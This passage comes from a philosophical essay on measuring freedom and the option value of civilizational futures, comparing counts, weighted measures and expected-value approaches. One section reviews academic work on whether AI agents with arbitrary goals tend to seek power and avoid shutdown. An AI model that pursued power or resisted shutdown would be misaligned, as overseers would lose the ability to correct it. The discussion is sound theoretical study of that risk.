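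Under a test of adequacy, each of the two plans would pass if it kept open enough futures in which people can judge their institutions and change their minds about how to live. If D1 and M are enough, both plans pass, and A gets no credit for its extra democracies. This resembles the ceiling in Foster's weaker theorem, except that only suitable options count towards it. The result is openly value-laden. Rawls says that his account rests on a conception of the person that people would recognize as liberal, and he looks for support in the public culture of democratic societies. That may be a sound basis for a democratic constitution, but people who prefer the confederation or the agrarian world may not share that culture.

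### Whether a weighted total is still a total of freedom

Carter's idea of non-specific value is an answer to Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, who regard overall amounts of freedom as redundant. According to Cote, they hold that we protect particular freedoms, such as speech, conscience and assembly, because these enable people to live good lives, or because a state must protect them to show its citizens equal concern and respect.

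In his 1990 textbook *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Kymlicka objects both to neutral measures and to measures that use people's purposes. A neutral count faces the problem O'Neill found with individuation, and even a successful count would have little to do with why anyone cares about liberty. Weights solve the second problem by tying the total to people's interests, but they make the total redundant, because we have to work out how important religious freedom is before we can give it a weight.

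This is a problem for Taylor's allies. Carter avoids it because he thinks freedom has non-specific value. He compares freedom to money, which people can sensibly want more of before they know what they will buy. He adds that liberals especially should hesitate to decide which freedoms are valuable, because they want the state to stay neutral between ways of life and often cannot tell which options are meaningful to whom.

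The comparison with money shows that someone can want more of a thing without having a particular use in mind, but it is less helpful for measuring options. Money comes in units that are worth the same whoever holds them, and prices show how much of one thing to give up for another. There are no such prices for comparing constitutions with a confederation of cultures.

Felix Oppenheim, another political philosopher whom Cote discusses, concluded from this difficulty that there is no such thing as overall freedom. He doubted that anyone can weigh one specific freedom against another well enough to say that Canadians are freer than Americans. On his view, we can list what each plan keeps open, but we cannot compare the plans overall. Listing is safe, and in many cases it may be the most honest report, but it does not help a civilization that has to choose a plan.

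### Kramer's compromise

Matthew Kramer tries to combine number and importance in one measure. He agrees with Carter that freedom is measurable and has value beyond the value of the acts it permits. But in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he multiplies the physical extent of a freedom by an evaluative factor. A freedom can add more to the total because it covers more physical action, matters more, or both.

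Suppose, in Taylor's example, that traffic rules stop 1,000 units of physical action in Britain and 100 in Albania, and that Albania's ban on religion stops another 200. Without weights, Britain loses 1,000 units and Albania 300, so Albania counts as the freer country. If each unit of lost religious freedom counts k times, Albania's loss becomes 100 + 200k, and Britain counts as freer only when k is above 4.5.

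Kramer's measure can therefore give the verdict that Taylor wants, but somebody has to choose the factor. If she raises it until Britain scores higher, the calculation cannot support the claim that Britain was freer, because she used that claim to set the factor. Kramer's supporters could answer that she should choose factors from a general account of what matters in human lives and apply them to every country. The result for Britain would then be informative, but the account would have to be precise enough to distinguish a factor of 4 from a factor of 5, and philosophers have no such account.

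The physical side of the measure can still settle some comparisons if people agree on limits for the factor. Suppose that every future in the running example has the same physical extent, and that all parties accept weights between 1 and some maximum k. Plan A's three unshared futures then score at least 3 in total, and Plan B's two score at most 2k. As long as k is no more than 1.5, B cannot overtake A, whatever the parties think of agrarian life. But people who disagree about religion or the fate of cultures are unlikely to accept so narrow a range. Even the mild figures in Taylor's example required a factor above 4.5.

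Kymlicka's objection also applies to part of Kramer's total. A high score can come from a high factor, which reflects a judgment of importance that someone has already made, or from physical extent, which is new information but which Kymlicka says we have no reason to care about. Carter objects that a government that wants to know both how much freedom its citizens have and how valuable it is would learn more from two separate figures than from their product. A score of 12, for example, could mean a lot of trivial freedom or a little freedom of great importance. Pellegrino's example of three musicians and failures shows why a single figure for amount is not enough either.

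In that example, Ludwig became a fine pianist without ever choosing music. Franz chose the violin late, after a poor childhood, and succeeded. Wolfgang drifted freely from one bizarre enterprise to another and achieved nothing. Pellegrino argues that if freedom alone determined how good a life is, Wolfgang would tie with Franz and rank above Ludwig, whereas most of us would rank Franz first and Wolfgang last. Carter can accept Wolfgang's high score for freedom as long as nobody takes it to measure how good his life was.

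### Whose judgment supplies the weights

Inflation measurement is one model for choosing weights. Cote points out that no single inflation rate fits all households, because prices rise at different rates and households buy different goods. Statisticians can weight bread and petrol by what households spend on them. The equivalent for options would be to weight each one by how much the person wants it, which seems respectful and requires no outside judge.

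An old objection to this is that it would let people become freer just by wanting less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a contented slave, who can satisfy all her desires because she has given up the ones that slavery frustrates. Berlin compared giving up such desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Philosophers call wants that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences".

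In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) considers Bob, who can become a doctor or a farmer and prefers medicine. A new government bans medical education, leaving farming as his only option, and Bob comes to prefer it. Costella applies a rule that Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu proposed in 2010. To compare two menus, we pick out the "essential" options from everything on either menu and count how many each menu has. If the essential options are the ones Bob likes best, then by his old preferences the menu before the ban has one and the menu after it has none. By his new preferences, the only essential option is farming, which is on both menus, so the menus tie and the ban seems not to have reduced his freedom.

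Many economists respond by replacing Bob's actual preferences with those that a person in his position could reasonably have. Medicine stays essential because someone could reasonably want to be a doctor. Costella sees problems with every version of this approach. If the theorist decides which preferences are reasonable, others will dispute the list. The philosopher Constanze Binder instead derives a person's reasonable preferences from that person's own deeper values and identities, so that one option ranks above another when it ranks at least as high according to all of them. But few people know how every option ranks according to each of their values, and an outside observer is even less likely to find out.

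Costella also uses Bob's actual preferences, but to identify which options help him express what he cares about. People do this partly by turning other things down, an idea she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone who becomes a farmer expresses little by it if farming is the only job. She therefore treats an option as essential if it adds to a person's chances to express himself. For that, he must be able to compare it with his favourite option, must not be indifferent between the two, and must not find it worse than the favourite in every respect he cares about.

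Medicine meets all three conditions even after Bob changes his mind. He can compare the two careers and is not indifferent between them. On the main accounts of adaptation that Costella reviews, people who adapt give different emphasis to their concerns, or weigh them badly, but the options still rank the same on each separate concern. Bob may now tell himself that fresh air matters most, but medicine still serves his wish to heal people better.

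| Bob's preference | Which options count as essential | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Only his favourite | 1 | 0 |
| Farming (adapted) | Only his favourite | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine | Those that add to self-expression | 2 | 1 |
| Farming (adapted) | Those that add to self-expression | 2 | 1 |

This neat solution needs less information than Binder's, since an observer has to know only whether an option is worse on every count. It does not make the measure value-free. Costella says that nobody can measure self-expressive value neutrally, because it depends on what the person values. The measure could still be impartial, as it treats Bob's values the same way as anyone else's. The condition about indifference is harder to accept, because it implies that if Bob would happily toss a coin between two excellent careers, the second adds nothing to his self-expression.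 Costella allows that it may add to his freedom in some other way, but her measure does not capture that.

A more serious limit arises when a society has shaped people's concerns from the start. Costella gives the example of a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse than a long dress in every respect. Because none of her concerns favours the miniskirt, having it as an option adds nothing to her self-expression, even though it might make her freer. Costella calls this "higher-order adaptation" and treats it as a separate problem.

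Preferences shaped by the loss of options are likely to be the main problem for a civilization. Bob grew up wanting to be a doctor and changed his mind after the ban, but two centuries into the permanent dictatorship of Plan A, nobody would remember anything else, and schools would have taught every child what to care about. People might then think democracy worse than dictatorship in every respect, in which case, by Costella's measure, losing D1 would not have reduced their self-expression at all. The same could happen more gently in the agrarian world of Plan B, where people might come to see nothing attractive in cities.

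An outside standard can count these losses because it does not depend on what the population has come to want. Taylor was willing to use such a standard, arguing that people can be mistaken about their own purposes and so cannot have the final word on whether they are free. Berlin feared that rulers would use this idea "to ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" in the name of what people would want if they were wiser. Rawls's two powers are a more modest standard, because they protect people's ability to form and revise their aims without specifying what those aims should be. The subjects of the dictatorship have lost something important by that standard, however content they are. But a devout traditionalist who wants her descendants to keep the faith may give less weight to the ability to revise one's aims, and she could fairly object that the standard favours her opponents.

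## The case for replacing option counts with expected value

Many economists value options without counting them or deciding which ones matter most to freedom. They hold that an option is worth keeping only because people do not yet know what they will want, or what is good. If they are right, we can ask how well things can be expected to turn out instead of how many options are left.

### Options as insurance

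Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate choosing a career. If she is certain that she wants to be a civil engineer and that she won't change her mind, being able to teach as well gains her nothing. If she is unsure, being able to teach gives her an alternative in case engineering turns out to be wrong for her.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick one thing from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if she thinks a menu at least as good as any part of it. She may also like two menus combined better than either alone, which would make no sense if she knew exactly what she was going to pick. Kenneth Arrow applied the same idea to the measurement of freedom in 1995. As Foster presents it, the measure is

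U(V) = p₁u₁(V) + p₂u₂(V) + … + pₘuₘ(V)

where p_j is the probability that the person will turn out to have preference j, and u_j(V) is the utility, under that preference, of the best option on menu V. Timing matters here. She chooses the menu first, then learns her preference, and then takes the best option.

Foster illustrates the measure with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On half her evenings she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on the other half the reverse. Film w is worth 5 to her on a dancing evening and −5 on a fighting evening. Film z is worth −3 and 3, and film y is worth 0 on both. If she has to commit to one film in advance, each has an expected value of 0. If she can choose between w and z each evening, she gets 5 on half her evenings and 3 on the other half, which averages 4. Adding y leaves the average at 4, because she would never pick it.

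With the same films, Arrow's measure violates the upward half of independence, the condition that adding the same option to two menus never reverses their order. Film z alone ties with film w alone, but adding y raises the menu with z to 1.5 and the menu with w to 2.5. The value an option adds therefore depends on the other options in the menu, as critics of the plain count have always said.

### A count is an equal prior

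Plans A and B have seven futures between them: D1, D2, D3, T, M, C and G. Suppose each has a 1/7 chance of being the one people will want, and only that future has any value, set at 1. Plan A has five of the seven, so its expected value is 5/7. Plan B has four, so its expected value is 4/7. These are the option counts divided by seven.

Now suppose we are sure that nobody will ever favour the permanent dictatorship T. Each of the other six futures then has a 1/6 chance of being favoured, and the plans tie at 4/6. Setting T's probability to zero has the same effect as removing T from the list of futures. Every row of the table comparing the plans at the start can be matched by a change in probabilities in this way.

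| What might turn out to be the favourite | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven futures, equally likely | 5/7 | 4/7 |
| Democracy of any kind, T, M, C or G, equally likely | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Any future except T, equally likely | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Democracy of any kind, M, C or G, equally likely | 2/4 | 4/4 |

Counting options equally thus gives the same ranking as an equal prior, which assigns every option the same probability of being the one people want. Foster proves a version that does not need the extreme assumption about value. He takes every possible ranking of the options to be equally likely, and sets an option's utility at the number of options that rank no higher than it, including itself. Larger menus then have higher expected utility. For a menu of k out of seven options, the expected utility of the best one is 8k/(k + 1), which is 6.4 for four options and about 6.7 for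 five. Going from one option to two adds 1.3, while going from four to five adds less than 0.3. So even under assumptions that give the same ranking as counting, a fifth option adds much less value than a second.

Foster takes the result to show that the plain count rests on unrealistic assumptions. A supporter of the count can fairly reply that she never made those assumptions. She may count options because she thinks choice is good in itself, and two rules can rank menus identically for different reasons. But anyone who counts options because the future is uncertain, as Weiss and MacAskill recommend, must justify treating the futures as equally likely to be wanted.

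The formula also handles near-duplicates well. If people who would have liked D2 or D3 best find D1 nine-tenths as good, then in the first row of the table Plan B gains 0.9 × 2/7 and overtakes Plan A, by 5.8/7 to 5/7. Nobody has to decide whether the three constitutions are one option or three, because the utilities already reflect how similar they are.

### Power averaged over goals

Researchers who study whether AI systems will seek power have run into the same problem. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between the states of a small artificial world, and a goal assigns a reward to each state. Its power in a state s is

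POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of (the best total reward obtainable from s − the reward for s itself)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Subtracting the reward for s removes what the agent gets merely for being where it is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Apart from these adjustments, it is Arrow's formula with goals in place of preferences.

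If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a permanently shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Likewise, five permanent futures give 5/6 and four give 4/5, so Plan A scores slightly higher.

Turner and colleagues note that the measure depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the most power. Their solution is to take any distribution, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each state. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, with the outcomes relabelled, at least as many versions favour the first state as the second. In that sense, most goals make it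 worthwhile to keep options open. But the proof gives every shuffled version the same weight, so it too relies on anonymity, here applied to goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about how a real agent will behave by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffle those numbers among the four acts, helping her has the highest value in only a quarter of the arrangements. But his actual values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, which a count of possible values leaves out. The count therefore doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that inventing further crimes would make him more likely to commit one.

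Thorstad also changes the artificial world by replacing the single shut-down state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Accepting this conclusion would mean that there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this objection gives up relying on the number of states, which the original argument about shutdown needs for its support.

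Turner and colleagues say they expect later work to extend their theory from ideal agents to trained ones, so they do not claim to forecast the behaviour of any real system. Thorstad's criticism mainly affects people who use the theorem for such forecasts, and it applies equally to forecasts about civilizations. For example, if we add a hundred more kinds of permanent dictatorship to Plan A, an equal prior makes it very likely that people will turn out to want one.

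In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gets mixed results even with desires chosen at random. Such desires are somewhat biased towards choices that lead to more choices later, but also towards leaving less to chance. Discussing the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that these biases conflict. More plans begin with an act that opens up further choices, which favours the act, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it. Gallow has "no idea" which bias is stronger in a given case.

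Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and gives the most exact account of what an observer can say without knowing an agent's goals. He assumes that the agent cares about something, that no set of goals is impossible, and that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. Under these assumptions, if one menu contains another, or a relabelled copy of it, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first menu as the second. Plan A contains a relabelled copy of Plan B, so if each plan let the agent choose any of its futures with certainty, every prior that treats the seven futures alike would make the agent at least as likely to choose A as B.

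This agreement no longer holds when plans offer only chances, as we can show by adapting Tarsney's proof to the seven futures. Under a veto plan, people can rule out one future, and a fair lottery picks among the other six. Under a boost plan, they can raise the chance of one future to 1/3, and the others each have a 1/9 chance. Suppose people would be happy with every future except one. The veto plan gives them a good future for certain, and the boost plan gives them an 8/9 chance of one. If instead they would be happy with only one future, the veto plan gives them a 1/6 chance of it, and the boost plan gives them a 1/3 chance.

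Both assumptions treat all seven futures alike, without specifying which are good, yet they rank the plans in opposite ways. To say which plan leaves people with more power, we have to judge how common good futures are. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived purely from first principles either leaves some situations non-comparable or fails to predict what agents will choose. He makes an exception for near-absolute power, which nearly every agent would want because it can secure almost any outcome, but no civilization choosing between realistic plans has that much power.

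### From potential to expected value

Writers on the long-term future often prefer the word "potential" to "options". The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers three possible meanings of "potential" and argues that only expected value is satisfactory.

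Greaves first considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. This value could fall if events ruled out a future, but she doubts that events ever make a future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. In a less exotic case, a totalitarian government takes over the world and has advanced technology to keep itself in power. It will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity has lost no potential on this definition, but Greaves thinks it has plainly suffered an existential catastrophe.

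Suppose the best future is worth 100, the dictatorship is worth 0, and humanity had an even chance of each before the takeover. If the takeover cuts the chance of the best future to 1%, expected value falls from 50 to 1, while the value of the best possible future stays at 100. Counting only "live" possibilities and ignoring remote ones would still require probabilities, because whether a possibility is live depends on how probable it is. Greaves thinks the natural way to use them is to take a probability-weighted average of the futures' values.

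She also considers a definition Ord mentions, the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. This definition excludes the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe largely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course under it.

The escape hatch is a serious problem for any metric that lists futures as simply open or closed. Such a metric could still count five futures under Plan A after four of them had become almost unreachable. But this shows only that a measure needs probabilities, which it can include without specifying which futures are good. In Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, a goal with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001 to the sum, so the takeover would cause a huge drop in measured power.

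We need the value judgment when we compare two takeovers. Suppose one makes the dictatorship 99% likely and another makes a flourishing democracy 99% likely. They narrow the range of outcomes equally, so we can call one a catastrophe and the other a success only if we rank the outcomes. Greaves can assume such a ranking because her subject is catastrophe, which is bad by definition. But people who want to measure how much choice remains may care about the narrowing itself.

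Greaves allows for more descriptive definitions if they pick out the cases that matter in practice. Whoever writes such a definition relies on her own beliefs about facts and values, and other people may find that it picks out the wrong cases. An option count could similarly serve as a rough guide to expected value. It could be computed without value judgments, but the reason for trusting it would still depend on them.

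### Whether later people would choose well

Arrow's formula values a menu by its best option under each preference. That is reasonable for Kamala, who will pick her own film tonight. Applying it to a civilization means assuming that people in later centuries will find out which future is best, be able to bring it about, and want to.

The assumption matters most in an argument about extinction. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill added in 2014 that a surviving humanity can still let itself die out later, whereas extinction is hard to undo. On this view, even someone who suspects the future will be bad should want humanity to survive for now and decide later.

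*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis in philosophy, replies that survival has option value only if later people are able and motivated to change course when things look bad. If they are that wise and well coordinated, the future is already unlikely to be bad. In the futures we have most reason to fear, people are powerful but unwise, or cannot cooperate, so they would not use the option.

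Suppose survival has equal chances of leading to a future worth 10 or one worth −10, and extinction is worth 0. If later people would always end a bad future, survival is worth half of 10, or 5. If they would do so only one time in twenty, it is worth 5 − 4.75, or 0.25. The option to end a bad future exists in both cases, but it is worth 95% less in the second. The thesis accepts that a little option value remains, for example if a small altruistic group could act when everyone else would not. It also notes that the option is dangerous, because a small group could use it to end a future that was going very well.

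This is an objection to one argument for preventing extinction. Someone who expects the future to be good has ample reason to prevent extinction without appealing to option value.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that later people would choose well. They might never discover what is morally valuable, or discover it and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral knowledge would change his aims could decide not to acquire it. Earlier decisions might also prevent even well-meaning people from acting on what they learn. The essay also uses expected value to weigh survival against variety. In its example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make all later civilization 5% less valuable by reducing cultural and moral diversity and entrenching authoritarian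 control. If the future without that government is worth 100 if humanity survives, refusing gives an expected value of 99 and accepting gives 95.

A list of open futures could not have settled that question, since extinction would close all of them and the world government would close some for certain. But the expected-value answer depends entirely on the 5% loss. Someone who values order more, and puts the loss at half a percent, gets 99.5 for accepting and should favour the world government, even if they use the same method and agree about bioterrorism.

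### Disagreement about the numbers

Foster thinks Arrow's measure is meaningful and easy to compute if people can agree on the utilities and probabilities. In disputes about the long-term future, they generally can't. Suppose a traditionalist gives the agrarian world G a 1/2 probability of being the best future and divides the rest equally among the other six. If only the best future has value, she scores Plan B at 9/12 and Plan A at 5/12. A student of constitutions who is equally confident in D2 scores A at 10/12 and B at 4/12. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about ends, and a neutral measure was supposed to let them avoid that argument.

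People's choices do not fully reveal the numbers either. In Arrow's formula, each probability is multiplied by a utility, so if we halve the chance that people will want G and double all the utilities that go with that preference, every menu keeps its score. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out more generally that models like Kreps's cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs using only her choices between menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, identified the set of possible later preferences essentially uniquely by letting people choose among a richer set of things. That helps an economist studying one person, but a civilization would still have no common scale for comparing what a traditionalist would gain from G with what a constitutional scholar would gain from D2.

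The probabilities may also depend on the choice, because people may adapt their wants to the plan they live under. If p_j is the chance that later people will have preference j, a government could use propaganda to raise the measured value of its plan. We can avoid this by letting j stand for a theory of what is good rather than a taste people may acquire. The probabilities then express confidence in moral theories, about which people disagree even more.

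Greaves also has to decide whose probabilities count. In one of her cases, a dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. The future has a much higher expected value on the public's evidence than on the inner circle's. She prefers probabilities based on an evaluator's evidence and accepts that the verdict may vary with the evaluator. Using objective chances instead raises the problem of choosing the level at which to describe the world.

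A defender of expected value can say that she has only made explicit the judgments that a count hides. This is a good reason to state one's assumptions, and it undermines the claim that an equal count is the safe choice when values are in doubt. But it gives opponents no reason to accept her figures. Some economists therefore rank menus without probabilities, though this leaves many pairs of menus unranked.

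### A paradox about the value of choosing

The other main reply to expected value is that choice matters in itself. Someone who buys insurance but is free to refuse it seems better off, in one way, than someone the state compels to buy the same policy. Arrow's measure gives both situations the same value if both people were always going to want the insurance.

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that nobody can consistently hold that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. In his example, someone may be able to buy insurance, skip it, or get the same insurance free. He sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice has this value, and adds the claim that cases like this exist.

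| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Rational Diversity | If it is rational to prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one | {buy, skip} is better than {buy} |
| Insignificance of Dominated Options | Adding options that any rational person must like less than one already there is no improvement | {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free} |
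| Harmlessness of Expansions | Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse | {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, and as {buy, skip} |
| Parity of No-Choice Situations | No single-option menu offers better freedom of choice than another | {free} is no better than {buy} |
| Transitivity | If V is at least as good as W, and W as U, then V is at least as good as U | Applies to all the menus |
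| Existence of Dominated Diversity | People may rationally differ over two options while having to prefer a third to both | Buying or skipping is debatable, but free insurance beats both |

The second and third conditions imply that {free} offers exactly as good freedom of choice as {buy, skip, free}. The third also implies that the full menu is at least as good as {buy, skip}, and the first implies that {buy, skip} is better than {buy}. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. This contradicts Parity, which rules out any difference between them because neither menu contains any choice. Gustafsson gives up the Value of Rational Diversity, the only condition that makes any menu's freedom of choice better than another's, and concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only as a means.

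People who think otherwise must reject one of the remaining conditions. Thomas Hurka rejects the Insignificance of Dominated Options. He says that a person with ten options can turn down nine of them and is responsible for doing so, which makes her more of an agent than someone who simply receives the best one. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss, without any pressure, offers to let her take any lower salary she likes. She now has a great many offers to refuse, but it is hard to see what she has gained.

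Gustafsson's further argument for this condition has two stages. He first adds to {free} two other free policies that differ from it in no way anyone could rationally care about, which should not improve her freedom of choice. He then makes the two extra policies worse, until one is the policy she has to pay for and the other is no insurance at all. This should not improve her freedom of choice either. Supporters of the plain count have to reject the first stage, because they count a duplicate as one more option. They avoid the paradox, but they have to accept that the red car really adds to the value of choice. Most people in Ferreira and colleagues' survey did think that even a terrible hospital added to a patient's freedom. Gustafsson can accept that the amount of freedom grew in some trivial sense, because his condition concerns the value of that freedom.

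Someone could instead reject the Harmlessness of Expansions, on the ground that only options a person could rationally choose make choice valuable. The set {buy, skip} has two such options, and adding free insurance leaves only one. Gustafsson imagines a case where the free policy is only slightly better than what each person would otherwise have picked, while people feel strongly about buying or skipping. Offering the policy would then do a little good but destroy a lot of valuable choice, so it might be best to withhold it, a conclusion he thinks a liberal should find absurd.

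Sen criticizes parity by comparing being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. He thinks it absurd to call you equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves you anything to choose between, so Sen must mean the freedom to lead the life you would choose. Kramer denies that single-option menus exist, because anyone who can do something can also refrain from doing it. Gustafsson avoids this objection by counting an outcome forced on someone as a single-option menu.

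The remaining two conditions are harder to reject. Pattanaik and Xu suggest that the weights people give to different attributes may vary with context, which could violate transitivity, but we can hold the context fixed in the example. A follower of Hume might deny that reason ever requires one preference over another, and so deny that anyone must prefer free insurance. She would then struggle to explain why a second car, identical to the first except for a defective gearbox, adds nothing of value. This reply is more appealing when the options are a civilization's possible futures, since few futures are better than the alternatives by everyone's standards. But Gustafsson needs only one clear case, because his opponents claim that choice is valuable in general.

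Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, drew a different lesson. They think "the value of choice" has two meanings. A menu can be valuable because it caters to many reasonable preferences, or because it gives people significant decisions to make. Free insurance helps with the first but removes the second. Gustafsson objects that we can still ask about the overall value of choice, which takes both into account, and that his conditions should hold for that. This is his least convincing reply, because if each condition seems obvious only under one of the two meanings, we have no reason to expect all of them to hold for the combination.

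Arrow's formula measures how well a menu caters to people's possible preferences, and does so clearly better than a count of options. But it doesn't measure the value of choosing for oneself. If a wise guardian discovered what each generation wanted and delivered it without asking, the civilization would score as high as one that had debated every future on its menu and chosen the same ones itself.

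## Whether futures can be told apart without a purpose

Counting futures, weighting them and averaging over what people might want all start with a list of separate futures. Arrow's formula is the least sensitive to how that list is drawn up, but only because it uses utilities, which are value judgments. Someone who wants to count futures without value judgments needs a way to list them that doesn't rely on utilities.

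Pattanaik and Xu, the economists who proved the theorem about counting, start from a finite set of options and leave open what an option is. They think that how finely to specify options depends on the context. Someone studying free speech, for example, may want to know whether people can criticize the government, not how many different sentences they can utter. A traveller can usually get a usable list of options from a timetable, but nobody has such a list of the futures open to a civilization.

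### What the partition can change

Suppose a partition has sorted every fully detailed history into kinds, and let N(V) be the number of kinds that menu V can reach.

If menu V contains every history on menu W, then N(V) is at least as large as N(W) under any partition, because V can reach every kind that W can. A coarse partition may make the two counts equal even when V has histories that W lacks. Now suppose each menu has histories the other lacks. W comes out ahead if we put everything that only V has into one kind and divide what only W has into ten, and V comes out ahead if we do the reverse.

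So the ranking by count is robust to the choice of partition only when one menu contains the other. In all other cases, including Plans A and B, someone can rank either menu higher by choosing the partition. A defender of counting has to show that one partition is correct, or at least that only a few are, without asking which differences between futures people care about.

### Equal units of space and time

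Steiner's formula, F / (F + U), has some built-in protection, because it compares the acts a person can perform with those that others prevent. If she can perform three acts and somebody prevents a fourth, she scores 3/4. If we divide each of the four acts into ten smaller ones, she scores 30/40, which is the same. (The ratio has a cost. Someone whom nobody prevents from doing anything scores 1, whether she can do ten things or ten thousand.)

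Uneven division still changes the result. If we split only the prevented act into five, her score drops to 3/8. Steiner therefore needs a rule that divides all acts equally, and Carter tried to provide one in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999).

One obstacle to counting options is that any act can be described in indefinitely many ways. A driver who puts her arm out of the window also signals a turn, and perhaps alarms a cyclist. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of action, each of these is a separate act, so the number of acts grows with the number of true descriptions. Carter instead follows Donald Davidson, who held that the driver makes one bodily movement, which we can describe in several ways. If we count movements, the total stays the same however many descriptions we add.

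Two people who can make the same movements may differ greatly in what they can bring about. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you cannot, Carter wants to say that I have more freedom, so he weights acts by the extent of their consequences. Where the consequences of two movements would overlap, as when someone could fire the same shot with either hand, he counts the overlap once.

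The other obstacle is that we can divide space and time without end, which gives everyone infinitely many possible movements. To avoid this, Carter chooses smallest units of volume and duration, lays the resulting grid over the world, and treats acts as different only if they occupy different cells.

Because Carter counts combinations of acts, the size of the cells can reverse a ranking. Suppose one plan lets a people choose once, permanently, among eight constitutions, while another offers only two but lets them switch whenever they like. Over the first twenty years, with ten-year cells, the first plan allows eight histories and the second allows 2 × 2 = 4. With five-year cells, the first still allows eight but the second allows 2⁴ = 16, and with one-year cells the second allows more than a million. If the finest grid is the right one, being able to switch between two constitutions ranks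 above a single choice among any number of them. Some people may believe that, but it is an opinion about the value of changing one's mind, and here it would follow from the choice of cell size.

Carter's rule against double counting would reduce the second plan's total, since many of its histories share long stretches. If he applied the rule strictly, he would count only the total region of space and time that people could affect. He would then not need the grid, but the freedom to switch back and forth would add nothing to the total.

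Shnayderman (2015), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, challenges how Carter's physical measure of freedom handles diversity. People who measure freedom by value and people who measure it physically agree that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of freedoms offers more freedom overall. But diversity seems to depend on how significantly the freedoms differ, and significance seems to be evaluative. Carter replies that diversity can be explained by how much the options overlap. A blue car and a red car would take the same traveller along the same road, so the second adds little freedom, whereas a train adds more. Shnayderman argues that this does not properly capture the judgment about diversity, and that the failure casts serious doubt on the whole physical approach.

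Several cases support Shnayderman. A government could turn the democracy D1 into the dictatorship T while keeping the same buildings. The same deputies could sit in the same chamber and raise their hands at the same moments, and most days would look the same to most citizens. Yet two villages with identical customs on opposite sides of the world have no space in common. Measuring by sheer volume gives even stranger results. The light from a powerful laser aimed at a distant star will spread through more space, over more time, than everything humans have ever built, so choosing which star to aim at could count for more than choosing whether to keep elections. I doubt that anyone who worries about humanity's options means to measure them this way.

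Carter accepts that his particular metric may fail to match common-sense comparisons and need revision. But if we adjust the physical units until they agree with those comparisons, our partition depends on the comparisons and on whatever purposes lie behind them.

### Counting only what someone can control

Researchers in robotics and AI have a different way to exclude irrelevant detail, which is to ignore any difference that the chooser cannot influence. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the most information that its actions can carry about later states of the world. If a is the action and s′ the later state,

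empowerment = the maximum of H(s′) − H(s′ | a)

over all the ways of mixing the available actions. H(s′) is the uncertainty about the later state, measured in bits, and H(s′ | a) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the action. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An agent scores highly if its actions lead to many different states and each action leads reliably to its own.

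Suppose a council can, with certainty, bring about either M, the polity shared by humans and AIs, or the democracy D1. If it is equally likely to choose either, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome before we know its choice and none afterward, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The measure that Heitzig and Potham derived from axioms gives the same result if each outcome is a goal and we ignore discounting, since log₂(1² + 1²) = 1.

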